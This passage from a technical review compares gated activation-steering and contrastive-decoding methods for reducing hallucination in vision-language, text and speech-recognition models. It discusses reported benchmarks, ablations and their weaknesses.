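where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive. The last formula is the mean of a Beta distribution, with a and b acting like counts of evidence for and against the current word being grounded in the image. RUDDER keeps gₜ between 0.05 and 1 and multiplies it by a maximum strength. For LLaVA-1.5, k is 5, c is 1 and the maximum strength is 20, which gives these values:

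| Similarity to CARD | Gate | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.25 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 15.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 18.9 |

The gate steers more when the hidden state already agrees with the image evidence. Zou and colleagues describe it as a "trust mechanism rather than an error detector". They argue that reinforcing CARD is safe when the two agree, while steering strongly at other times could make the text less fluent or make the model omit real objects. The drawback is that steering may be weaker just when the model is about to invent an object.

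The gate is also meant to steer weakly at function words, but it does so only if their hidden states point clearly away from CARD. A hidden state perpendicular to CARD still gets half the maximum strength, and the lower limit of 0.05 applies only when the similarity is below about −0.5.

#### Accuracy and speed

RUDDER reduced CHAIRs by an average of 24.4% and CHAIRi by 23.6%, relative to the unsteered models, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Zou and colleagues also tested a version with constant strength. The table shows CHAIRs in percent with beam search, which compares several candidate continuations.

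| Model | No steering | Constant strength | Beta Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.8 | 35.2 | 33.1 |
| Idefics2-8B | 48.6 | 31.4 | 29.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 38.2 | 27.4 | 26.2 |

Constant-strength steering achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction for each model. The gate's extra benefit was small but consistent, at 1.2 to 2.6 points across three models and three ways of picking tokens. On POPE with greedy decoding, LLaVA's accuracy was 85.3% without steering, 85.9% with constant-strength steering and 86.5% with the gate. For InstructBLIP, constant-strength steering did as well as the gate.

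Zou and colleagues chose the maximum strength and k that minimised CHAIR on 100 separate MSCOCO images while keeping at least 95% of the original coverage. The coverage requirement guards against gains that come only from mentioning fewer objects, although it still allows coverage to fall by up to 5%.

RUDDER slows generation only slightly. On LLaVA-1.5, each token took 18.2 milliseconds with RUDDER, 17.6 without steering and 27.7 with VISTA. Averaged over the three models, RUDDER kept 96.0% of the original speed.

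### Steering when attention is low

BRACS, described by Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, steers only when the model's attention to the image is too low. It measures this attention by averaging the raw attention scores, before the model normalizes them to sum to 1, over all image tokens and all heads in a layer.

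If the average is above a threshold (−5 for LLaVA-1.5), BRACS does nothing. Otherwise, it calculates the smallest change to the hidden state that would raise the average to the threshold. The size of the change is proportional to the shortfall, so an average of −6 gets a change ten times as large as an average of −5.1. The change is in the direction that raises the average fastest, which depends on the image and the layer.

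To test the signal, Jana and colleagues sorted about 3,000 object words from LLaVA's captions into nine equal groups by attention score. About 28% of the words in the lowest group were hallucinated, compared with 9% to 12% in the higher groups. Words with low attention were therefore more likely to be hallucinated, but most of the words in the lowest group were correct. That group would also contain only about a quarter of all hallucinated words if the other eight groups all had rates of 9% to 12%.

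With greedy decoding, BRACS lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs from 47.8% to 40.0% and its coverage from 78.9% to 77.3%. The model ran at 80% of its original speed.

### HALMES

Instead of relying on one measure, HALMES trains a classifier to predict when a hallucination is coming. It controls contrastive decoding, which AOD also uses to adjust the output scores. Here the second set of scores comes from a distorted input, such as a noisy image:

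new score = (1 + α) · normal score − α · distorted score

This lowers the scores of tokens that the distortion makes more likely. Like constant steering, it can damage words that were already correct. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns it on only when its classifier detects a risk.

#### Training the detector

A small neural network uses attention measurements to compute a hallucination risk score. Its training data comes from model descriptions of 5,000 MSCOCO images, in which CHAIR identified the hallucinated nouns. Each training example pairs measurements from the text before a noun with a label for whether that noun was hallucinated. The measurements cover how much attention goes to the image in every layer and head, how much goes to the prompt and to the earlier text, and how spread out the attention is. During generation, the network uses measurements from a sliding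 window of recent tokens, so it can turn on contrastive decoding before the model reaches the noun.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, the detector caught 86.4% of hallucinated nouns and falsely flagged 12.9% of correct ones. On InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 87.2% and 19.9%. A detector trained on one model and tested on the other falsely flagged about 34% of correct nouns, so each model needs its own detector.

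The training data may make the detector's task easier than it looks. Hu and colleagues discard correct nouns that come after the first hallucinated one in an answer, so the remaining correct nouns tend to come earlier than the hallucinated ones. The detector could therefore do fairly well by estimating how far into the answer each noun is. It could estimate this from attention, because the average attention to each earlier token tends to fall as the text grows.

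Their measurements also complicate the idea behind BRACS, which uses low attention to the image in layers 12 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5 as its warning sign. Before hallucinated nouns, they found lower attention to the image than normal in early layers but higher attention in middle and deep layers. The studies used different models and measured attention differently, so both findings could be right, but a low-attention rule may not work for newer models.

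#### Does the timing matter?

HALMES turned on contrastive decoding at about 70% of steps, which is surprisingly often given its thresholds. Hu and colleagues set them to allow false alarms for at most 5% of correct nouns, and only about one object mention in seven was hallucinated, so even a detector that caught every hallucination would turn on before fewer than a fifth of the objects. The detector probably behaves differently during generation, where its window can end at any token.

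The timing HALMES chooses for contrastive decoding still seems to help. Hu and colleagues compared it with turning contrastive decoding on at random for 70% of steps, and with repeating cycles of seven steps on and three off. The table shows percentages averaged over five contrastive decoding methods on the same 100 images.

| When contrastive decoding is on | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
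| Never | 37.0 | 14.5 | 38.8 |
| Always | 36.4 | 13.1 | 40.7 |
| Random 70% | 36.9 | 14.6 | 40.8 |
| Seven steps in every ten | 36.5 | 14.7 | 41.0 |
| HALMES | 32.4 | 12.3 | 44.8 |

This is better evidence than the TLVS ablation that choosing the right moments helps, because the number of interventions is about the same. The sample is small, though. Comparing the detector with a rule that turns on contrastive decoding late in the answer would show whether the detector does more than track position.

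In the main experiments, HALMES lowered CHAIRs for all ten combinations of two models and five contrastive decoding methods. On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell for seven combinations, stayed the same for one and rose for two. HALMES was slightly slower than using contrastive decoding throughout, even though it turns contrastive decoding off for about 30% of steps.

### One decision per question

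Some tasks don't need a steering decision at every token. For questions with two possible answers, *Say What You Know* (Wei, Kong and colleagues, 2026) decides once per question whether to steer. It trains a probe to predict the correct answer from the last hidden state before the model answers. The method keeps the model's answer if it matches the probe's prediction. Otherwise, it runs the model again with a learned vector added to the embedding of the token just before the image.

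The steering strength at each token depends on how far apart the probe's probability and the model's probability are. In one example, the probe gives "anomalous" a probability of 0.72 and the model gives it about 0.07, so the strength is 0.65.

On three tasks, probe-gated steering turned 1.5% to 3.3% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 17% to 19% when the same method steered every question. Much of this difference is built into the method, since the gate can't change an answer that the probe agrees with. The gate also can't correct an answer when the model and the probe are both wrong.

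If the steering network were trained only on questions where the probe and the model disagree, the target would always be the opposite of the model's answer, and the network could learn to reverse answers without using the image. Wei and colleagues discourage this by also training on questions where the two agree and requiring those answers to stay the same.

Steering raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.8% on M-HalDetect, which tests whether a model can detect hallucinations in image descriptions. The probe alone also scored 80.8%, so a user who only wants the answer could use the probe. Steering is more useful when the model also has to explain its answer. On a video task, a language model rated 86.8% of the steered model's explanations as having good visual support, compared with 53.8% of the explanations the unsteered model gave when it had to justify the probe's answer.

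The second run is needed only when the two disagree, so the added computation was 12.7% of a run per question on one task and 23.7% on another. The method can't yet gate individual words in a caption because it needs a choice between two known answers.

### Comparing the gates

| Gate | Steers more when | Extra work | Errors it may miss | Needless pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLVS | The image changes the prediction | A second run at every step | Invented words that the text alone predicts | Correct words that depend on the image |
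| RUDDER | The hidden state agrees with CARD | A few vector operations per step | Invented words that don't match CARD | Function words, often at about half strength |
| BRACS | Attention to the image is low | One small calculation per steered layer | Invented words with high attention | Correct words with low attention |
| HALMES | The detector predicts a hallucination | A small classifier, on top of contrastive decoding | Hallucinations without the usual attention pattern | Correct nouns that trigger false alarms |
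| Probe-gated steering | The probe and the model disagree | A second run for some questions | Questions that both get wrong | Questions that only the probe gets wrong |

Another possible problem is jitter, where the strength jumps up and down between neighbouring tokens. TLVS can reduce it by averaging each token's strength with the previous token's smoothed strength, but this also spreads a sudden increase over later tokens. With equal weights, a jump from 0.13 to 1.05 at "fork" would become 0.59, and the next word would get 0.36 instead of 0.13. Zhang and colleagues leave smoothing off by default.

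HALMES turns contrastive decoding on when the risk stays above one threshold for a set number of steps, and off when it stays below a second, lower threshold. The evidence that the second threshold helps is mixed. In a test on AMBER images, the hallucination rate was 41% with a single threshold and 31% with the chosen gap of 0.10 between two thresholds, but it was 45% with a gap of 0.05 and 46% with a gap of 0.15. Probe-gated steering makes only one decision, so it can't switch on and off repeatedly.

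RUDDER steers more when the model seems grounded in the image and BRACS steers more when it doesn't, yet both reduce hallucination. The strong results for constant steering in RUDDER suggest that the method's steering direction matters more than its timing. Researchers could test this by reversing the Beta Gate, so that it steers more when similarity to CARD is low, while keeping the average strength the same. If the reversed gate worked equally well, RUDDER's choice of when to steer would add little.

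## How does it work for text and speech, where there is no image to remove?

The image/no-image comparison works because the evidence for an answer arrives as a separate input. This is also true of some text tasks. For example, a model that summarises a report can run again without the report, and the difference shows which words depend on it. But when a text model answers a question from memory, the facts are in its weights, so there is no separate input to remove. Removing the question would only show which words depend on the question. If the question is what cracking your knuckles causes, the false answer "arthritis" depends on it as much as a true answer would.

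A gate for a model without image input needs another signal. Researchers have tried probes trained on true and false answers, the effect of an instruction in the prompt, and the position of the hidden state along the steering direction. Removing the audio wouldn't help in speech recognition, because recordings without speech make the model hallucinate.

### Checking the answer as it forms

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) builds on inference-time intervention. Its method, FASB (flexible activation steering with backtracking), monitors an answer as the model writes it and can delete the last few words and try again.

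1. As in inference-time intervention, they train a probe on each attention head and select the heads with the most accurate probes, here 24. Each probe estimates the probability that an answer is true as sigmoid(θ · x), where x is the head's output at the last token of the question and answer. FASB uses the probe's weights, θ, as the steering direction for that head.
2. From the tenth token of a new answer onwards, the program averages the 24 probes' estimates that the answer is false. Call this average D.
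3. If D exceeds a threshold, the program deletes the last ten tokens.
4. The model writes on from there with rθ added to the output of each chosen head. The strength r is αD, where α is a fixed maximum.

With the settings for TruthfulQA, α is 60 and the threshold is 0.4. If D reaches 0.55 at token 17, FASB deletes tokens 8 to 17 and steers from token 8 onwards with a strength of 33 (60 × 0.55). It does this only once per answer, then stops monitoring and keeps the strength constant for the rest of that answer, so the strength varies only from one answer to another. The probes read values that the model has already computed, so the main extra computation is generating ten tokens a second time.

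#### How selective is it?

At a threshold of 0.4, FASB intervened in 304 answers within the first ten tokens, in 94 between tokens 10 and 20, and in 9 after that. Since monitoring starts at the tenth token, FASB restarted those 304 answers from the beginning. Cheng and colleagues cross-validated over two runs, so the counts may cover one half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. If they do, FASB steered nearly every answer, 407 in total. FASB scored 80.6 at this threshold and 78.2 at a threshold of zero, which steers every answer that reaches ten tokens. Deciding whether to steer therefore seems to matter little here.

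The table shows the ablations on Llama 2 7B Chat. The first score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, in percent. The second is the percentage of multiple-choice questions where the model gives the correct answer the highest probability.

| Version | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| Every answer, fixed strength | 76.1 | 38.3 |
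| Flagged answers, fixed strength | 82.1 | 43.0 |
| Full FASB | 80.6 | 48.7 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9 |
| No backtracking | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Backtracking to the start of the answer | 81.6 | 48.8 |
| Checking the finished answer, then starting again | 82.0 | 50.7 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that adapting the steering strength helps. It does for multiple choice, but a fixed strength did 1.5 points better on written answers, their main measure. The multiple-choice gain may also come partly from the probes. If the steering strength depends on the probes' output for each candidate answer, that output can affect the model's score for that candidate.

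The FASB paper credits selectivity for the six-point gap between steering every answer and steering only flagged ones. But its scores for steering every answer are identical to those it reports for inference-time intervention, which may differ from FASB in other ways. If FASB flags nearly every answer, selectivity can't explain much of the gap.

#### Is it too late to steer after an error?

Without backtracking, the score was lower than with no steering. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that steering after the model has gone wrong comes too late. But the reported baseline answers may have come from a different set-up. At thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, FASB should steer few answers or none, so it should score about the same as the baseline, 66.5. It scored 54.9 at both, mainly because only 84.4% of its answers were informative, compared with 99.5% for the baseline. If 54.9 were used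 as the baseline instead, steering without backtracking would be an improvement.

The 18-point gap between FASB with and without backtracking doesn't depend on the baseline, so steering early helps. But going back to the start worked slightly better than going back ten tokens, and checking only the finished answer worked at least as well. The benefit of monitoring each token is the computation it saves.

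Stronger steering also made answers less informative. At α = 60, 93.9% of answers were truthful and 85.8% were informative. At α = 100, the figures were 97.8% and 18.5%. A simpler version of FASB replaces the trained probes with the average head outputs for true and false answers and steers along the difference. It had the highest product of the two measures, 83.9, with 88.4% of answers truthful and 95.0% informative. This fits a general concern that a probe direction that separates true answers from false ones may not be the one that makes a model truthful.

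The directions carry over to other questions. Cheng and colleagues applied the probes trained on TruthfulQA to multiple-choice versions of two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probability the model gave to true answers rose from 49.5% to 59.3% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 67.6% on TriviaQA. Inference-time intervention reached 56.5% and 66.5%, so most of the improvement didn't require FASB's additions.

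### Imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte use the same teacher-forcing comparison as for images, but they remove an instruction instead of evidence. They have a model write a response with an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic. They then feed the same response through the model without the instruction and take the difference between the two sets of hidden states. This difference shows how strongly the instruction steers the model at each token. In the sycophantic responses they examined, the effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from sycophancy.

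They then train a small replacement for the instruction, which they call a prompt steering replacement (PSR):

h′ₜ = hₜ + α · max(0, w · hₜ + b) · z

The direction z is the same at every token. The gate, max(0, w · hₜ + b), sets the steering strength from the current hidden state and is zero wherever w · hₜ + b is negative. Training adjusts w, b and z so that the steered hidden states match those that the instruction produced, in the steered layer and all later ones. The training data includes only coherent responses in which the instruction worked, so a PSR could in principle do better than the instruction. Once trained, the PSR needs neither the instruction nor a second run of the model.

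Heyman and Vandeputte compared PSRs with constant steering on three personality traits. The table shows how strongly the responses expressed the traits, on a scale of 0 to 100, when each method was just strong enough to lower coherence to 80.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference of averages | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| One layer, trained, constant strength | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
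| One layer, trained, with gate (PSR) | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| All layers, trained, constant strength | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| All layers, trained, with gate (PSR) | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

When the method steered a single layer, the gate added 10 to 12 points, but training the direction added much more for the two Llama models. When the method steered every layer, the gate made almost no difference. The hidden states suggest this is because the model itself partly varies the steering strength by token, as the gate does. Steering every token equally has an effect unlike a prompt's in the layer where it is applied, but in later layers the effect becomes more like a prompt's, stronger at some tokens and weaker at others.

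The gate mattered more for formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing in JSON. With one layer steered, Phi-3-mini complied 11.6% of the time at constant strength and 62.8% with a gate, compared with 72.5% when given the instruction in a prompt. With all layers steered, the rates were closer, at 61.9% for constant strength and 69.0% with gates. For several kinds of instruction, training barely moved the hidden states closer to those a prompt produces, which suggests that a single direction can't reproduce everything a prompt does.

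None of this shows that PSRs reduce hallucination. "Hallucinating" was one of the three traits, but the aim was to make the models hallucinate more, and the scores given above are averages across that trait, "evil" and "sycophantic". Researchers could train a PSR on an instruction to state only what the model is sure of, but it would probably inherit the instruction's side effects, so if the instruction mainly made the model hedge, the PSR would learn to hedge at the right tokens.

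### Which tokens should a limited budget go to?

The comparison of the TLVS gate with constant steering changed which tokens were steered and, probably, the total amount of steering. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) separates these two factors by limiting every gate to the same share of tokens. All gates use the same layer, direction and strength, and each token is steered at full strength or not at all.

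The direction v comes from a sparse autoencoder. It is the sum of the vectors for the ten features most elevated in texts with the target behaviour compared with neutral texts, scaled to length 1. The direction u is either v or −v, whichever points towards the wanted behaviour. For reducing toxicity, u points away from toxic text.

Their first gate, contrastive feature projection (CFP), steers the tokens that are least aligned with the wanted behaviour:

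steer at step t if hₜ · u ≤ τ

CFP sets τ on separate examples so that the gate uses its full budget. It steers less when the hidden state already agrees with its direction, which is the opposite of RUDDER's rule. It needs one dot product per token, and it reads the hidden state just before steering it, which avoids the timing problem of the visual KL gate in TLVS.

CFP treats a brief dip in alignment in the same way as a long drift. The second gate, closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering (CLABS), adds a running memory:

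eₜ = s* − (hₜ · u − μ) / σ

ēₜ = (1 − β)ēₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ, limited to between 0 and 1

Here eₜ is how many standard deviations the current token falls short of a target alignment s*, and ēₜ is a weighted average of recent shortfalls. The program steers with probability pₜ. Eshraghi and colleagues set s* to 0.75, β to 0.2, κₚ to 1 and κᵢ to 0.2, and adjust p₀ to fit the budget.

Suppose p₀ is −0.5 and every token has average alignment, so the shortfall eₜ is always 0.75. At the first token, the memory ē is 0.15 and the probability of steering is 0.28. After many such tokens, ē approaches 0.75 and the probability approaches 0.40. If the shortfall instead alternates between positive and negative values of the same size, those values nearly cancel out in ē. A lasting shortfall moves the probability by 1.2 times its size, and an alternating one by about 1.02 times. At these settings,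 the current token therefore affects the probability far more than the memory does.

A gate that responds to its own effects could oscillate, steering too much and then too little. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS settles in a simplified linear model, where a share φ of each token's alignment carries over to the next and steering adds a fixed amount g. With their settings, this mainly requires g to be no larger than φ. The proof doesn't cover a real language model, whose response to steering isn't linear.

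#### Results on toxicity and emotion

The text experiments tested the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B by making text less toxic or more fearful or sad, but did not test hallucination. At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour two to three times as much as steering random tokens or steering where the model was uncertain about the next token. With about half of the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the emotional shift from steering all of them.

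In an ablation on Gemma with half of the tokens steered, toxicity scores fell by 0.12 when the gate ignored alignment, 0.15 when it used only the memory, 0.21 when it used only the current token, and 0.24 when it used both. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.02 to 0.03, so using the current token clearly helps, and adding the memory to it gives a modest further improvement.

Choosing tokens carefully also kept the text more fluent. Eshraghi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. When Gemma followed ordinary instructions, steering every token away from toxicity raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering half of the tokens gave a perplexity of 30.2 with random selection, 24.5 with CFP and 23.9 with CLABS.

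The program also keeps each steered state's component along v between 0 and 40, which slightly complicates the comparison between CFP and a random gate with the same budget. Gemma's strength for toxicity is −35, so a token with a component of 5 moves by only 5, while one with a component of 40 moves by 35. CFP picks tokens with larger components, so it pushes further in total than the random gate. This could explain part of its larger effect on toxicity, though it makes its better fluency more impressive.

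These gates also rely on a direction that measures, at every token, how far the text is from the goal. Such a direction is easier to find for toxicity than for truth, because a false sentence can use the same words and tone as a true one. FASB's probes could provide this measure for truth. Running CFP with the probes' average estimate in place of hₜ · u would test whether choosing which tokens to steer also helps with factual errors.

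### A controlled comparison

Most papers on these methods report results on their own choice of models and scoring. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) compares 15 methods that change how a model answers without retraining it. It covers five models and three benchmarks, though not every combination. Its controls include training data that doesn't overlap with the test questions, simple baselines, confidence intervals and, for some methods, several judges.

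The main comparison uses Llama 3 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA. The score is the percentage of answers that another language model judges both truthful and informative. Greedy decoding scored 61.1% on all 817 questions. Each change below is relative to greedy decoding on the same questions.

| Method | Questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly random sampling (temperature 0.3) | 817 | +1.0 |
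| Inference-time intervention, best of four strengths | 100 | −2.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | −2.0 |
| DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of early and late layers | 200 | −1.0 |
| TRACE-LD, a learned adapter | 817 | −2.0 |
| Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer | 817 | +3.1 |
| Asking the model to reason first | 200 | +12.0 |

The score with inference-time intervention differed by two questions out of 100, and the unsteered model's score on 100 questions varied from 58% to 61% between runs. This rules out a gain as large as the 33-point rise in truthfulness first reported for Alpaca, but a small gain is still possible. Cheng and colleagues found a gain of almost 10 points on Llama 2 7B Chat, though they used a different judge and the questionable baseline described above. Sun suggests that instruction tuning may already provide much of what these methods can add, but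 did not test this.

The choice of judge affected scores more than most methods did. Llama 3.3 70B, the original judge, gave the greedy answers a score of 61.1%, while Qwen-235B gave the same answers 50.6% and GPT-6 Astra gave them 39.4%. The 3.1-point gain from self-criticism became a 3.9-point loss under GPT-6 Astra, mostly because of revisions that were longer than the original answers. There are no human labels to show which judge was right, so gains of a few points under a single judge, such as the differences between the better versions of FASB, are weak evidence.

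#### What a learned adapter changed

Sun also studied how TRACE-LD works. It reads the model's hidden states without changing them, so it is not activation steering. It adds a correction of at most 2 in either direction to the output score of each possible next token, and a learned gate can scale the corrections down to zero. Sun trained TRACE-LD on 512 pairs of answers from HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark.

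Over 2,946 generated tokens, TRACE-LD changed the model's choice of token at 15.3% of positions. Of the changed tokens, 53% were function words and 45% were content words. The changes were spread evenly over the beginning, middle and end of the answers. The gate averaged 0.997, so it was almost fully on throughout.

Sun describes the changes as diffuse and untargeted, which the even spread and the gate support. The 53% share of function words is harder to interpret without knowing their share of all tokens, but it is about what random changes would produce, since function words make up roughly half of ordinary English text. Some function words also matter a great deal, since adding "not" reverses a claim. Even so, the gate never learned to switch off at harmless words, although it could have. In all four sets of judgments, including a repeat by the original judge, TRACE-LD's answers scored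 2.2 to 4.4 points lower than greedy ones on informativeness, and none showed a clear gain in truthfulness.

The adapter's failure doesn't show that gated steering fails in the same way. It would be easy to repeat the count for FASB or a PSR, and this would show whether steering changes the words that state the facts.

### Invented transcripts in speech recognition

Whisper is a widely used speech recognition model. Its encoder turns audio into hidden states, one for each short stretch of sound, and its decoder writes the transcript from them. It was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody checked by hand, and some recordings of noise or music came with unrelated text. Whisper often writes a fluent sentence when a recording contains no speech.

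Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, steer Whisper's encoder to prevent hallucinations on non-speech audio. They label non-speech clips using Whisper's built-in speech filter, which discards a clip if Whisper assigns a high probability to "no speech" and has low confidence in its transcript. Non-speech clips that pass the filter count as hallucinations.

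Their first method takes the average hidden state of the discarded clips minus that of the hallucinated ones, and adds a multiple of this difference at every position in the audio. The second uses a sparse autoencoder. A simple classifier picks the 10 or 25 features that best predict hallucination, and the program then shifts each of them by a fixed amount:

z′ = z + α · s · z̄

For each chosen feature, z is its current value, z̄ is its average value, and s is −1 if the feature is positively associated with hallucination and +1 if it is negatively associated. The autoencoder then turns the shifted features back into a hidden state.

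All values in the table are percentages. The first column is the hallucination rate on about 27,000 test clips without speech. The other columns are transcription error rates on real speech, measured by word for English (LibriSpeech's clean test set) and by character for Chinese (FLEURS).

| Model and method | Hallucination rate | English errors | Chinese errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no steering | 72.6 | 3.5 | 22.0 |
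| Small, hidden states, last layer | 65.6 | 3.5 | 32.3 |
| Small, hidden states, three layers | 40.6 | 5.0 | 62.4 |
| Small, features, last layer | 14.1 | 4.5 | 79.0 |
| Large-v3, no steering | 86.9 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Large-v3, hidden states, last layer | 82.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Large-v3, features, last layer | 29.0 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| Large-v3, features, two layers | 27.3 | 3.7 | 59.9 |

Steering the features reduced the hallucination rate far more than steering the hidden states directly, but it raised errors slightly in English and severely in Chinese. Part of this increase comes from the autoencoder, which was probably trained without Chinese speech. For the large model, passing hidden states through the autoencoder without steering raised the Chinese error rate from 9.3% to 19.1%, averaged over layers.

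The hallucination rate is calculated from the filter's two measurements, not from reading the transcripts. Steering could lower it by making Whisper more likely to output "no speech", even if the transcripts stayed the same. That would still help anyone who relies on the filter. It is also easy to lower the rate by making the model worse at transcription. Steering the features in the small model's first layer cut the hallucination rate to 0.9%, but the English error rate rose to 124%. The error rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.

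Fine-tuning still reduces hallucination slightly more than steering does. Calm-Whisper, an earlier method that retrains a few attention heads in the decoder, had a hallucination rate of 15.5% on one set of city sounds and an English error rate of 2.2%. Steering features in two layers of the large model gave a hallucination rate of 19.9% on the same sounds.

Both methods apply the same shift at every position in the audio and leave the decoder unchanged, so the steering doesn't vary by token as Whisper transcribes. This is true even of the feature method. The autoencoder's output is a weighted sum of its features, so shifting some of them by fixed amounts adds the same vector to every reconstructed hidden state. Aparin and colleagues could add that vector to the original hidden states instead, which would show how much of the damage on Chinese comes from the reconstruction. A gate could then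 limit the shift to stretches of audio that seem to contain no speech. This would matter most for recordings that mix speech with long pauses, where a constant shift also affects the words that Whisper should transcribe.

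## How much does it reduce hallucination, and at what cost?

TLVS cut the share of captions that contain an invented object by a third for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by half for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but generation took about twice as long. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results without and with TLVS, in percent. HallusionBench is a set of questions about illusions and misleading images.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
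|---|---|---|
| CHAIRs | 46.0 → 31.2 | 24.0 → 12.0 |
| CHAIRi | 12.8 → 9.7 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Coverage, CHAIR captions | 78.9 → 82.2 | 86.7 → 83.9 |
| AMBER hallucination rate | 36.4 → 19.7 | 29.0 → 16.7 |
| AMBER coverage | 50.3 → 51.8 | 51.6 → 51.2 |
| POPE accuracy | 85.09 → 89.78 | 86.90 → 87.33 |
| HallusionBench accuracy | 45.7 → 46.5 | 55.5 → 63.2 |

The improvements on captions are too large to be chance. If the CHAIR test used 500 images, as most do, TLVS reduced the number of captions with invented objects by about 74 for LLaVA and 60 for Qwen. Coverage hardly changed on AMBER. On POPE, Qwen gained only about 40 correct answers out of 9,000, which could be noise. On AMBER's questions about attributes, LLaVA's F1 score rose from 65.6 to 73.0, but Qwen's fell from 83.8 to 82.7.

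Zhang and colleagues also compare TLVS with direct preference optimization (DPO), which changes the model's weights so that it prefers corrected answers to the original ones. Both methods learn from RLHF-V. DPO did better on HallusionBench for LLaVA (51.3% accuracy against 46.5%). For Qwen, DPO produced a smaller share of invented objects on both CHAIR (3.5% against 5.2%) and AMBER (3.1% against 3.8%), but its CHAIR captions covered only 62.7% of the objects, compared with 83.9% for TLVS. TLVS did better on most other measures, including LLaVA's CHAIRs (31.2% against 43.2%). However, a model trained with DPO runs at its normal speed.

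### Which part does the work?

The ablation adds the parts of TLVS one at a time. The first two versions steer at a constant strength. All figures are percentages.

| Version | LLaVA: AMBER hallucination rate | LLaVA: AMBER coverage | LLaVA: POPE | Qwen: AMBER hallucination rate | Qwen: AMBER coverage | Qwen: POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.4 | 50.3 | 85.1 | 29.0 | 51.6 | 86.9 |
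| Raw direction | 35.9 | 45.4 | 86.8 | 26.8 | 50.8 | 86.8 |
| Refined direction | 28.1 | 44.5 | 88.7 | 20.0 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| Refined direction and gate | 19.7 | 51.8 | 89.8 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 87.3 |

The raw direction lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate by 0.5 points, refinement lowered it by another 7.8, and the gate by another 8.4. For Qwen, the reductions were 2.2, 6.8 and 3.3 points. The raw direction, the part that depends on choosing image-sensitive tokens, accounted for 3% of the total reduction for LLaVA and 18% for Qwen. These shares depend on the order the parts were added in. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the raw direction with the gate, so we can't tell how much refinement matters once the gate is in place.

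Constant steering lowered coverage for both models, and the gate restored it. For LLaVA, the raw direction caused most of the loss, and refinement added only 0.9 points. For Qwen, refinement caused most of the loss.

The raw direction looks better on AMBER's other measure, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, which fell from 12.0% to 7.4% for LLaVA, although the starting value is unusually high. *Mitigating Entangled Steering*, which introduced a rival method, MESA, reports the same hallucination rate for unsteered LLaVA (36.4%) but a share of 10.6%. Hu and colleagues measured a rate of 33.2% and a share of 7.3% without steering, so 7.4% would not be an improvement on their baseline.

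#### A gate can also give up some of the reduction

In Hu and colleagues' ablation of DARES, steering LLaVA at every step resulted in an AMBER hallucination rate of 4.6%, but coverage was only 28.2%, compared with 50.9% without steering. Adding the gate restored coverage to 50.3% but raised the hallucination rate to 22.9%, which undid much of the reduction.

The DARES gate compares the model's current attention to the image with its attention while processing the prompt. It steers when the difference is more than 0.7 times the average difference so far in the answer. Because this threshold is below the average, the gate probably steers at most steps, and the relatively few it skips seem to matter a lot for coverage.

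In TLVS, the gate both reduced hallucination and improved coverage. This may be because the gate can steer at a strength of up to 1.5 at the steps where the image matters, possibly more than the constant strength used in the ablation. Zhang and colleagues don't report that constant strength, so this is hard to check.

#### The missing controls

The TLVS paper also includes results for VTI, which doesn't select tokens by visual sensitivity. On LLaVA, VTI had a lower AMBER hallucination rate than the raw TLVS direction (27.0% against 35.9%) and slightly higher coverage (47.2% against 45.4%). *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* reports similar figures for VTI, 28.1% and 47.6%, so this result seems reliable. The raw TLVS direction scored higher on POPE (86.8% against 84.8%).

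This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token selection, because VTI takes its text direction from a single token and also steers the image encoder, and the two methods use different layers and strengths. The raw direction lowered coverage by almost five points, so it wasn't simply too weak. The comparison provides no evidence that selecting tokens produces a better direction for describing images.

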